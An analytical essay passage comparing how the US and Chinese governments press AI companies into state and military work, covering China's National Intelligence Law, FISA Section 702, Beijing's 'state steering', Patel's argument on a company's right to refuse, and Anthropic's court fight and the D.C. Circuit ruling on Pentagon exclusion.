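According to CEPA, American companies may refuse defense work or attach conditions to it, while Chinese law requires companies to support the state's aims. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, obliges organizations and citizens to assist state intelligence work. American law also compels some cooperation. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act requires telecommunications companies to help the government monitor foreigners abroad. But that duty is limited to a defined task, Congress has to renew the statute, and a company can challenge an order in court.

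In practice, Beijing controls AI companies less directly than the law suggests, through what the Cairo Review calls "state steering". Officials use procurement, computing power, licensing and party connections to guide companies that remain private, and a law passed in 2025 reaffirmed the place of private business in the economy. Officials avoid taking direct control because a seized lab would lose its best engineers, an obstacle that Washington also faces. According to the journal, there is no known evidence that China's AI labs are deeply involved with its military, but Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China. Judged by their military work, American labs may be closer to their state than Chinese labs are to theirs.

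Patel thinks Washington is copying the system it wants to defeat. He argues that the reason to want America to win is to protect societies in which a company can say no, and that a government that destroys companies for refusing has given up that reason. The standard answer is that Americans elect their government, so its demands have an authority that the Communist Party's lack. Patel replies that an election doesn't oblige anyone to help a leader violate people's rights. His reply rebuts the claim that companies have a duty to obey, but it doesn't show that the two systems are alike.

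The outcome of each clash is better evidence than either slogan. In China, investment fell across whole industries after the crackdown that began with Jack Ma's share offering, whereas Anthropic sued the US government, defeated the secondary boycott and went public.

American pressure has narrowed the gap in what the state asks of its labs, and the D.C. Circuit narrowed it further by letting the Pentagon exclude a company for openly refusing to allow a particular use of its technology. A large gap remains in how a company can respond, though it is widest for a developer that can pay for months of litigation and much narrower for a small startup.
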